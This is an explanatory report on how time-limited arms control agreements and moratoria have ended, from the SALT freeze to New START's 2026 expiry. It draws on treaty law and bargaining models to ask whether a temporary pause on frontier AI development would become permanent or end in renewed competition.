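# Time-limited agreements: do temporary arms limits and AI pauses become permanent, or end in renewed competition?

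## What is a time-limited agreement, and how can it end?

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons (the missiles and bombers that can reach the other country's homeland), expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries without agreed limits on these weapons for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, 2026).

New START was a time-limited agreement, meaning that its obligations ended on a stated date unless the parties acted to continue them. States have put end dates on limits for battleships, missiles and uranium enrichment, and scientists and legislatures have declared temporary halts to particular technologies. Some researchers now want governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI) development temporarily. Under most of their proposals, the limits would eventually end, but few people have worked out how,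 as Finke noted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The older agreements are probably the best available evidence of what to expect, though none limited anything quite like AI.

### Kinds of limit

Article XIV of New START set a term of ten years and let the two governments extend it by up to five more (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*).

An interim agreement has an end date too, but it is meant to keep things as they are while the parties negotiate a fuller agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze each side's number of missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a lasting treaty.

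The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, on the same day as their five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty barred both countries from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles, and Article XV gave it "unlimited duration". The same article contained a withdrawal clause, which let either country leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The country had to describe those events in its notice, but each government judged its own interests, so the clause was easier to use than its wording suggests. New START had nearly the same clause, with three months' notice instead of six.

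Negotiators can also put an end date on a single provision. Lawyers call this a sunset clause. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, traces the term to the United States in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal. A sunset clause makes all or part of a treaty lapse automatically, on a fixed day or after a set number of years. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had partial sunsets, so different limits on Iran's nuclear programme ended in different years. Kouroutakis also distinguishes sunsets that depend on a condition from those that depend only on the calendar. In investment law, the term means nearly the opposite. Under the "sunset clause" of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in the energy sector, a state that withdraws still owes its obligations to existing investors for another 20 years.

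A moratorium is a halt to an activity that the people declaring it describe as temporary. Governments can impose one by treaty or by law, but many moratoria are voluntary pledges that governments, companies or groups of scientists can take back. A voluntary moratorium doesn't need ratification, and anyone taking part can break it without notice. Even so, several nuclear powers went more than 25 years without a test explosion while no test ban covering all of them was in force.

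### What happens if nobody acts

The default at expiry is what happens at the deadline if no party acts. New START's default was to lapse. If either party raised extension, both had to consider it, but neither had to agree. A government that wanted to end the limits could let the date pass without giving notice or citing an extraordinary event. The United States did not reply to a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

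The parties to the ABM Treaty reviewed it every five years, but it stayed in force by default, regardless of the outcome. A government that wanted to withdraw had to announce its decision and give reasons.

An agreement can also have an end date and still continue by default. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, was to run until at least the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice. Finke observes that a party needed no reason to give notice.

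The choice between these defaults determines who has to act. When a limit lapses by default, any party whose consent is needed to extend it can end it by stalling. If the limit continues by default, a party that wants to leave has to withdraw, though this may be easy. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation), thirty years after signing it for an unlimited time.

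A limit can be permanent in law or in practice. It is permanent in law if its text has no end date, and permanent in practice if the parties keep following it, whatever its text. The ABM Treaty was permanent in law but not in practice, while a voluntary moratorium that nobody ever broke would be the reverse. People who worry that a temporary AI pause would become permanent are mostly worried about permanence in practice, such as a pause that is temporary on paper but that governments renew every two years for half a century.

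### Five outcomes

When a limit has an end date, its story can go in five ways.

- Replacement by a fuller agreement: the parties conclude a new treaty on the same subject, and it takes over from the old one. New START replaced a US-Russian treaty of 2002 in this way, and the older treaty terminated on the day New START entered into force.
- Formal extension: the parties use the procedure in the text, or amend the text, and the legal obligation runs on. The United States and Russia agreed on 3 February 2021 to extend New START by five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, two days before the first ten years ran out.
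- Observance after expiry without legal force: the obligation ends, but the parties stay within the old limit, either because they have pledged to or because none of them chooses to go past it.
- Lapse into competition: the obligation ends, at least one party starts doing what the limit had ruled out, and its rivals respond in kind.
- Collapse before the date: a party withdraws early, or breaks the terms so badly that the others stop complying. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, when many of its limits had years to run. A collapse can also begin with a breakout, a sudden or secret move past the agreed limit to gain an advantage.

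A single agreement can have more than one of these outcomes, as New START did. The parties extended it at the first deadline, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and after the second deadline Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. It therefore makes more sense to classify what happens at each deadline than to classify the agreement as a whole.

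The third and fourth outcomes can also be hard to tell apart at first, because missiles and warships take years to build. Ten months after New START expired, there were still no negotiations on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Restraint without a treaty may last, or it may only be the early part of a race.

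### What treaty law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for ending a treaty (FCDO, 1980). The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states through settled practice. The convention does not cover voluntary pledges.

Article 54 provides two ordinary ways out of a treaty. A treaty can end, or a party can leave it, under the treaty's own terms. A treaty can also end at any time if all the parties consent, so no treaty is strictly permanent. If all the parties sign a later treaty on the same subject and intend it to govern from then on, the earlier one terminates automatically (Article 59).

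Under Article 56, the parties to a treaty with no provision on ending or leaving it have no right to withdraw, unless they evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who wanted to make an AI treaty hard to leave could therefore omit the exit clause. But in Finke's view, a state with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to break the agreement instead.

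Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty. A state may not use this ground to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. States can invoke the rule only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*.

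Finke suggests that the test might be met for an AI treaty if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the countries inside it. This argument may be weaker than it looks, because that danger would be among the first things negotiators discussed, and it would then be hard to call it unforeseen. A withdrawal clause written for that case would be a safer way out.

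A party to a two-party treaty may also terminate or suspend it if the other party commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose (Article 60).

However a treaty ends, the parties no longer have to carry it out, but rights and legal situations that already arose under it remain (Article 70). If a country scrapped missiles under the treaty, expiry does not restore them, but the country may immediately start building new ones.

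### Training compute, compute caps and frontier models

To train an AI model, a developer runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust the model's internal numbers, known as parameters, until it performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total count of these operations. For the language models behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

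A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term has no fixed definition, and the group changes as better models come out. Policymakers often use training compute as a stand-in for capability because the most capable models have tended to be trained with the most compute, and a number of operations is easier to write into a rule than a level of ability.

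A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Finke explains that even a cap below the amount developers commonly use would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would let developers keep getting more out of the same computation. Suppose, for illustration, that improved methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers under an unchanged cap could build a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. A cap is therefore closer to pacing than to a pause. Pacing means slowing the improvement of frontier AI without necessarily halting it.

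A cap can also end gradually. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which loosen the limit once they are met, from termination conditions, which end the whole agreement. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because a cap that keeps rising eventually restricts nobody. Termination conditions have little precedent. Finke reviewed the exit terms of eight treaties or treaty regimes, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The terms mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave before the goal had been reached.

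### Two opposite fears about an AI pause

Governments might never lift a temporary pause. If ending it required every party's consent, a single government could keep the limits in place after researchers had solved the problems that justified them. Finke warns that some groups might also spend money and effort on keeping the limits even after safe development became possible. The world would then go without whatever benefits more advanced AI could bring, such as better medicine or faster economic growth.

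The other fear is that the pause would end on time and a faster race would follow. Developers who were confident that the limits would expire could spend the pause building up chips, methods and other preparations to use as soon as it ended. This buildup is called an overhang. If it were large enough, several years of progress might arrive in a few months, leaving governments little time to respond.

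Past agreements are better evidence about the first fear than the second. The first is that temporary limits outlast the reasons for them, which historians can check, at least where people agree on what the reasons were. The second is harder to test because it requires comparing the race that followed a limit with the race that would have happened without one. Rivals who distrust each other enough to let a treaty lapse would probably have competed hard anyway, so a build-up after expiry does not prove that the treaty made things worse.

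The obvious remedies also conflict. A pause that lapses unless everyone renews it protects well against permanence, but poorly against a race starting on a date everyone knows in advance. A pause that continues until the parties agree to end it has the opposite problem. The same pause could also lead to both outcomes, if governments kept renewing it for many years while the overhang grew, and then one of them walked out.

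## Why do negotiators put an end date on an agreement?

Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied a random sample of 234 international agreements in *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) and found that over 80% of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones have a fixed term. Koremenos thinks a short term can make a government's promise more believable. Many scholars of international relations would not have expected so many fixed terms, because they assume that a government makes a promise believable by binding itself, and a treaty that lapses in five years does little to bind it.

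### Insurance against a bad split

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, set out the argument as a formal model. Two states can both gain by cooperating, but they can't tell in advance which of them will gain more. The model then goes through these steps:

1. The states agree on a split of the gains that reflects their bargaining power.
2. They carry out the agreement for one period and see what each of them gets.
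3. They try to work out how much of the result came from the agreement and how much was noise, meaning variation with some other cause, such as a bad harvest.
4. If they signed for one period, they now renegotiate to correct the split, which has a cost. If they signed for two periods, they have to live with the split they got.

Suppose the gains are worth 10 points in each period and both states expect to get 5. In practice the agreement will favour one of them by 8 to 2, and neither knows which. Under a two-period agreement, each state ends up with either 16 points or 4. If they sign for one period and then reset the split to 5 each, losing half a point each in the process, each ends up with either 12.5 or 6.5.

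The average falls from 10 to 9.5, so a state that cared only about the average would choose the longer agreement. A more cautious state might give up the half point to avoid the risk of ending up with 4.

Random variation from year to year makes the insurance less valuable. If the 8–2 result came from one year's weather, the next period would probably have been more even, and the states would have gone to the trouble of renegotiating terms that were fine.

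Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, used this reasoning to predict that fixed terms would be more common when the results of cooperation are uncertain and when the states dislike risk, and less common when the fixed term itself is more burdensome. The predictions fit the random sample well.

The insurance argument also explains how a short term can strengthen a promise. Koremenos argues in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016) that governments often break agreements because events have made the terms much worse than they expected, and that an agreement that allows for such surprises gives them less reason to break it. A government that is losing out may put up with two more years of bad terms but not twenty.

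### How good is the treaty evidence?

The sample comes from the United Nations Treaty Series, a collection of more than 50,000 registered agreements. Koremenos (2009) explains in *The Continent of International Law* that she listed the agreements under selected headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, put each list in random order, and checked each agreement against rules for inclusion. At least two people coded the text of every agreement. A separate group judged what problem the states were trying to solve, so that the coders' views of the problem would not affect how they recorded the agreement's design.

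In an early version of the sample, with 145 agreements, this second group found serious uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation in 80% of economic agreements, 68% of security agreements, 48% of environmental agreements and 43% of human rights agreements. The economic and environmental figures are close to the shares of those agreements that have fixed terms, as the theory would predict. But there were only about 25 agreements in each subject other than economics, and the coders had to infer uncertainty from background research, often without any record of what the negotiators thought.

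Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, raise a different objection, which is that theories like this one leave out the agreements partners already have with each other. Two governments might choose a five-year term because their last agreement had one and worked well, even if they now face little uncertainty.

The sample also leaves out informal agreements, so it is no guide to voluntary moratoria.

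Only 13 of the agreements, around 6% of the sample, have no time limit, withdrawal clause or escape clause, according to Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. About 70% have a withdrawal clause, and 19% have an escape clause, which excuses a party from some obligations in difficult circumstances. Negotiators who reject an end date therefore usually choose another kind of exit.

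The most useful number for judging whether temporary limits last would be the share of fixed-term agreements that governments renew. Koremenos (2019) writes in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that many fixed-term agreements are followed by another, or even a series of them, but she gives no count. A count would be hard to get from her sample because it includes an extended agreement only once and treats a renegotiated agreement as a new one, so someone would have to trace each chain of agreements separately. We might not learn much about arms control from an overall rate anyway, since so many fixed-term agreements deal with trade, aid and finance.

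### Twenty-five years of coffee agreements

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise coffee prices, and the importing countries agreed to help enforce them. A country's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant position, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change.

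Koremenos argues that the exporters could not have settled this dispute in a permanent agreement. With a limited term, the African countries could accept small quotas for a few years and then ask for more. The members changed the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one.

The United States, a major importer, had its own reason to prefer a short commitment. It disliked cartels in principle but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies and push those countries towards the Soviet Union. Koremenos thinks it would probably not have joined an agreement without an end date.

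Koremenos tells this story in reply to Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar who had measured the durability of agreements by how long they stayed on the official US list of treaties in force. On that measure, each coffee agreement that ended counts as a failure. Koremenos prefers to measure how long the cooperation lasted, which was about 25 years over a series of coffee agreements. She sees even the end of the series as a success, because by then coffee prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over.

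That last claim is probably too generous. The members had settled their dispute over shares in three earlier renegotiations, but they could not agree on new quotas in 1989. The quota system broke down that July, before the Cold War had ended, and coffee prices then fell sharply.

### A long future makes for hard bargaining

An end date can also help states reach an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states first have to choose one of several agreements that would benefit them all but that they rank differently. They then have to enforce it, although each of them could gain for a while by cheating.

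Earlier theorists, who concentrated on enforcement, concluded that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. Fearon accepted this but showed that a long future also makes bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms if those terms will last for decades.

In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both bear a cost for as long as they have no agreement. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait is

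t = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of going without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. A low r means that they care a lot about later years.

In Fearon's example, x − y is 1, each state's cost is 5 and r is 10%. The expected wait for a settlement is then one year, and the chance of settling within the first year is about 63%. Halving r to 5% doubles the expected wait to two years and lowers that chance to about 39%.

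The model also implies that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will be short-lived, because they have less to win by holding out. A treaty's end date speeds up talks in this way only if both sides believe the terms will be open to change when it expires. If they expect to renew the treaty on the same terms, they are bargaining over the whole future and have a strong reason to hold out.

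The result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. States can often agree on a compromise between the two, and in that case, Fearon says, bargaining theory does not clearly show whether a long future causes delay.

There is some evidence that an end date helps negotiators reach agreement sooner. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, compared how long a random sample of agreements on different subjects had taken to negotiate. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long as those that had one or that the parties otherwise expected to be short. The researchers present this as a choice between a quicker agreement and a potentially more durable one.

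Although the sample was random, governments chose which agreements got end dates. They may have chosen simpler agreements, or ones that mostly copy an earlier text, which would be quick to negotiate anyway. The sample also contains only talks that succeeded. If open-ended talks fail more often, the comparison understates the difficulty of negotiating without an end date. A fixed term may not save negotiating time overall, since two short negotiations take as long as one twice the length. The main benefit is that cooperation starts earlier.

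An end date also gives the next round of talks a deadline, though a deadline only helps if negotiators take it seriously. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass in 1990 and 1993. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline was less credible because the law allowed a two-year extension. Treaties that are easy to extend may have the same weakness.

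### Why a known last day can undo cooperation

So far the end date has mostly helped. The trouble is that it may also remove the reason to comply.

If two rivals agree to limit their missiles for exactly ten years and are certain that the agreement will then end for good, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth year, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both therefore expect cheating in year ten. Complying in year nine can't prevent it, so they cheat in year nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

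A numerical example helps show what prevents the unravelling. In each period, each side gets 3 points if both show restraint and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

Now suppose that there is no end date and that a single act of cheating leads to racing forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point received next period. (A patient government has a high discount factor, which is the same as a low discount rate.) The two choices are worth:

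- Restraint: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)
- Cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if the discount factor δ is at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and cheating only 14, so the agreement holds.

Now suppose each agreement lasts for one period and the parties renew it with probability q. If they don't renew it, both race from then on. Future cooperation counts for less because it may never happen, so restraint holds only if δ × q is at least 0.5. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, q has to be at least about 0.56. At that probability, the parties expect the agreement to last a little over two terms in total, so they don't need to believe it will last for generations.

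Longer terms make it easier to prevent cheating. If each agreement lasts five periods and everything else stays the same, a renewal probability of about 0.23 is enough to prevent cheating in the final period, when the temptation is strongest. Renewal would bring five more periods of restraint, which is worth waiting for even if renewal is fairly unlikely.

All of this works only while renewal is uncertain. If one side learns during the last period that the agreement won't be renewed, q, the probability of renewal, drops to zero and that side should cheat at once. Announcing that a treaty won't be renewed could therefore lead to cheating well before the treaty expires.

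Fearon thinks the last-period problem has little practical importance because small changes to the game can make it disappear. For instance, it can disappear if the players don't both know when the last period is. Cooperation that might end at any time fits that condition, but a treaty usually states its expiry date. The parties still don't know whether they will renew it, so any protection from the last-period problem has to come from that uncertainty.

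The example leaves out a good deal:

- Detection takes time. A state that can cheat for three years before anyone notices collects the 5 points for longer, so it needs a stronger reason to hold back.
- The probability of renewal isn't fixed. It depends on how the parties behave, and on elections and events that have nothing to do with the agreement.
- Expiry doesn't always lead to racing. If the parties would probably keep to the limits anyway, the last day matters less.
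- The payoffs stay the same every year. In a race for a new technology, the prize for getting ahead could grow while the agreement is in force.
- Cheating is the only way to prepare. In reality a party can build up an overhang without breaking any rule.

The numbers therefore don't indicate how likely any real treaty is to survive, but they do show that a short agreement depends on the parties' confidence in the next one. This fits the coffee case, where the members could expect to keep cooperating while their shares remained negotiable.

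### When one side expects to grow stronger

In the insurance argument, both sides can want a short term because neither knows who will do better. But sometimes they can see that power is shifting. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up the better terms it could get later if it signs an agreement that is hard to leave. It will therefore often ask for an easy way out, such as a sunset or withdrawal clause, or for a larger share of the benefits now.

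Suppose an agreement produces 10 points a year, and the rising state can insist on 4 of them today but will be able to insist on 6 in ten years. A 20-year agreement on today's terms gives it 80 points. Two ten-year agreements give it 40 and then 60, or 100 in total. The declining state would like to lock in today's split, but it can get the long agreement only by offering a larger share. If it offers 5 points a year from the start, the rising state gets 100 points either way and, leaving aside any preference for earlier gains, has no reason to insist on the shorter term.

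This was also partly true of coffee, since the African growers could see that their production was rising. In arms control, the equivalent is a fixed ratio between two forces, like those in the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936. A growing power may accept such a ratio for a while and later resent it.

Meyer also argues that shifts in power help explain why weak agreements often become more constraining. Cooperation can therefore last even if the initial agreement is easy to leave.

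The reason for an end date probably affects what happens when it arrives. If the parties chose a short term because they were unsure about the results, they renegotiate with better information and often a shared interest in continuing. If one of them wanted a short term because it expected to be stronger by then, it demands more, and the other has to decide whether the agreement is still worth having. Two rivals might each expect to be the stronger one in five years. They would easily agree on a short term, but at least one of them would be wrong, and the renewal talks could be much harder than either had expected.

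## What happened when limits on nuclear arsenals ran out?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each had some reason to expect that the next few years would favour it. The Soviet Union was quickly adding missile silos and submarines. The United States had no plans for more of either, but it was years ahead in putting several warheads on a single missile. The two governments froze part of the competition for five years while they negotiated. Over the next half century, they replaced one temporary agreement on strategic weapons with another.

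### The five-year freeze

The Interim Agreement, reached in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new silos for long-range missiles after 1 July 1972. This left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could still increase its submarine missile tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one.

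Article VIII of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), published by the Federation of American Scientists, limited the freeze to five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. The text had no renewal procedure. The two governments agreed to keep to the limits from the day they signed, about four months before the agreement took legal effect.

The US Congress approved the agreement but disliked the Soviet lead in launchers. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Congress would probably have been much less willing to accept unequal numbers if the agreement had had no end date.

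### Competition moved to warheads

The Interim Agreement limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes, which satellites can photograph) but not the number of warheads each missile carried. Both countries could therefore enlarge their arsenals during the freeze by replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

The US government knew this when it signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, projected that the warheads on Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, would rise from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without any new silos. Of the 1,000 silos, 550 would hold a missile with three warheads and 450 a missile with one. The navy also put Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each, into 496 submarine tubes.

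| | 1972 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,672 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,358 | 2,338 |
| US strategic warheads and bombs | about 5,700 | 10,563 |
| Soviet strategic warheads and bombs | about 2,500 | 10,271 |

Between 1972 and 1990, the number of launchers barely changed, while the US warhead total nearly doubled and the Soviet total roughly quadrupled. The 1972 warhead figures are Pentagon estimates. The 1990 figures come from data the two governments exchanged for a later treaty, START I, whose rules undercounted the weapons on bombers, so the real increase was larger.

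President Ronald Reagan also wrote in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders* (1986) that Soviet strategic weapons had quadrupled since 1972. His figures for shorter periods are less reliable. In the letter, he wrote that Soviet missile warheads had risen from about 5,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000, an increase of at least 80%. In a statement ten weeks earlier, he had put the 1979 figure at about 7,000, which would make the increase closer to 30%.

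The freeze on launchers failed to stop the growth in warheads but probably didn't cause it, because the United States had started its multiple-warhead programme before the talks began. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* attributes this failure to bad timing. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but started a year later. In the meantime, the United States successfully tested the new warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and then had little reason to give them up.

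It is also unclear how much the freeze limited launchers. Even according to the American briefing notes, the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more.

### October 1977: the freeze expired

The two governments had planned for the end date. In November 1974, their leaders met at Vladivostok and agreed that a successor agreement would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985. They thought they could finish negotiating it in 1975, according to the *Vladivostok Agreement*.

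The talks were still far from finished when President Jimmy Carter met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 23 September 1977, ten days before the freeze expired. The Soviet record of the meeting is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977). The two men were only 90 apart on the total number of missile launchers and bombers, with Carter proposing 2,160 and Gromyko 2,250. The main obstacles were American cruise missiles and the multiple warheads on the largest Soviet missiles. The freeze had limited neither, so five years of competition in these weapons had made the next agreement harder to reach.

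The United States announced the same day that it would keep to the freeze while the talks continued if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later. Two White House officials later explained in a 1986 note to the national security adviser (*Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*) that both governments deliberately avoided using identical words so that nobody could treat the statements as a binding agreement. The American side had a practical reason to do this, because under US law a president needed a treaty or an act of Congress to accept a binding limit on weapons.

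The freeze expired on 3 October 1977, but both countries kept observing its main limits. By 1986 American officials were accusing the Soviet Union of one clear violation, using leftover facilities at old missile sites, which was minor compared with building new silos.

The five-year deadline also affected the ABM Treaty, which had no end date. On 9 May 1972, before either agreement was signed, the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, formally stated that if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, US supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty".

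Smith told the Soviet Union in advance what the United States might count as an extraordinary event under the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause. The aim was to make the Soviet Union take the next round of talks seriously, because it could lose the limits on American missile defences if they failed. But his statement was unilateral and did not commit the United States to withdraw.

Five years passed without an agreement, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. It still valued the treaty, so its threat to withdraw was never very strong.

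### SALT II: limits without a treaty in force

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, finally signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It allowed each country 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each could have:

- 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles alone
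- 820 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles based on land.

SALT II also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, but not the total number of warheads. It was due to end on 31 December 1985.

These limits left both arsenals plenty of room to grow. In 1979 the United States had only 550 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union had about 600, as Reagan pointed out in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986).

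Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had defended the emerging deal to senators in November 1977. He predicted that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 300 launchers and bombers, leaving its forces well below the level the US government expected without an agreement, while American programmes could go ahead as planned (transcript in Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). Reagan argued nearly the opposite in his August 1986 letter, writing that without SALT II the Soviet Union would not necessarily build much more than it already planned. Each administration's estimate supported its own policy, and nobody could check either estimate.

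The Senate never voted on the SALT II treaty. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980). Both governments kept to most of the limits anyway. In 1982 Reagan, a critic of the treaty, promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. But the Soviet Union stayed at about 2,500 launchers and bombers and never cut to the 2,250 that the treaty would have required.

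This restraint continued through a very bad period in relations. Neither country abandoned the limits when Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in late 1983, and the restraint lasted a few months past the treaty's end date.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He cited Soviet violations, especially a new type of land-based missile, the SS-25. He also argued that SALT II would already have expired if the Senate had approved it, though the end date didn't force him to make a decision.

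The limits were also about to become harder for the United States to meet. Until then it had complied mainly by retiring old submarines. It now wanted to put cruise missiles on more of its B-52 bombers, and equipping the 131st would take it over the limit of 1,320 unless it scrapped other weapons. It went over the limit that November. The Soviet Union said in December that it would stay within the limits for the time being.

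The number of launchers did not surge after the SALT limits ended. The United States had 2,283 launchers and heavy bombers in 1979 and 2,246 in 1990, while the Soviet Union had 2,504 and 2,500. Reagan had promised not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. Both governments were also negotiating large cuts by then, and the Soviet economy was in trouble. This case is therefore weak evidence that the expiry of limits causes an arms race.

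### START I, the Moscow Treaty and the end of the ABM Treaty

The next binding limits on strategic offensive weapons took effect on 5 December 1994, 17 years after the freeze expired. START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to check.

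START I was to last 15 years, and the parties could extend it for five years at a time. They had to meet to consider an extension at least a year before the treaty expired.

The ABM Treaty ended while START I was still in force. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. The withdrawal had little to do with the reason Smith had given in 1972, because the two countries had since agreed on much fuller limits on offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty had no end date, yet it ended after almost 30 years, twice as long as START I would last.

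The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. Russia had made its cooperation on START II conditional on the ABM Treaty, so the end of that permanent treaty also ended the chance of limiting one of the most dangerous types of offensive missile.

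Three weeks earlier, in May 2002, the two countries had signed the Moscow Treaty. Each promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by 31 December 2012. The treaty was due to expire that day, so the limit would have applied for only one day. Neither country had to destroy the warheads it removed, and the treaty had no inspections of its own.

START I expired on 5 December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had hoped to have a successor treaty by then, but the negotiators needed a few more months. The two countries did not use START I's extension procedure, but the presidents promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the old treaty.

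The United States and Russia were still bound by the Moscow Treaty, but the START I inspections stopped, and new ones could not begin until New START took effect on 5 February 2011. The 14-month gap did no obvious harm.

### New START and the ten months since it expired

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year.

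The five-year extension in 2021 used all the extra time the treaty allowed. The parties could keep the limits after the extension ended only through a new agreement or informal promises.

Much of New START had stopped working by the time it expired. Both countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended the regular exchange of data. In the last full exchange, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420.

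In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Messmer thinks Putin mainly wanted to avoid an expensive arms race while Russia was concentrating on its war against Ukraine. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. It also left out new Russian strategic weapons that the treaty did not limit, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo.

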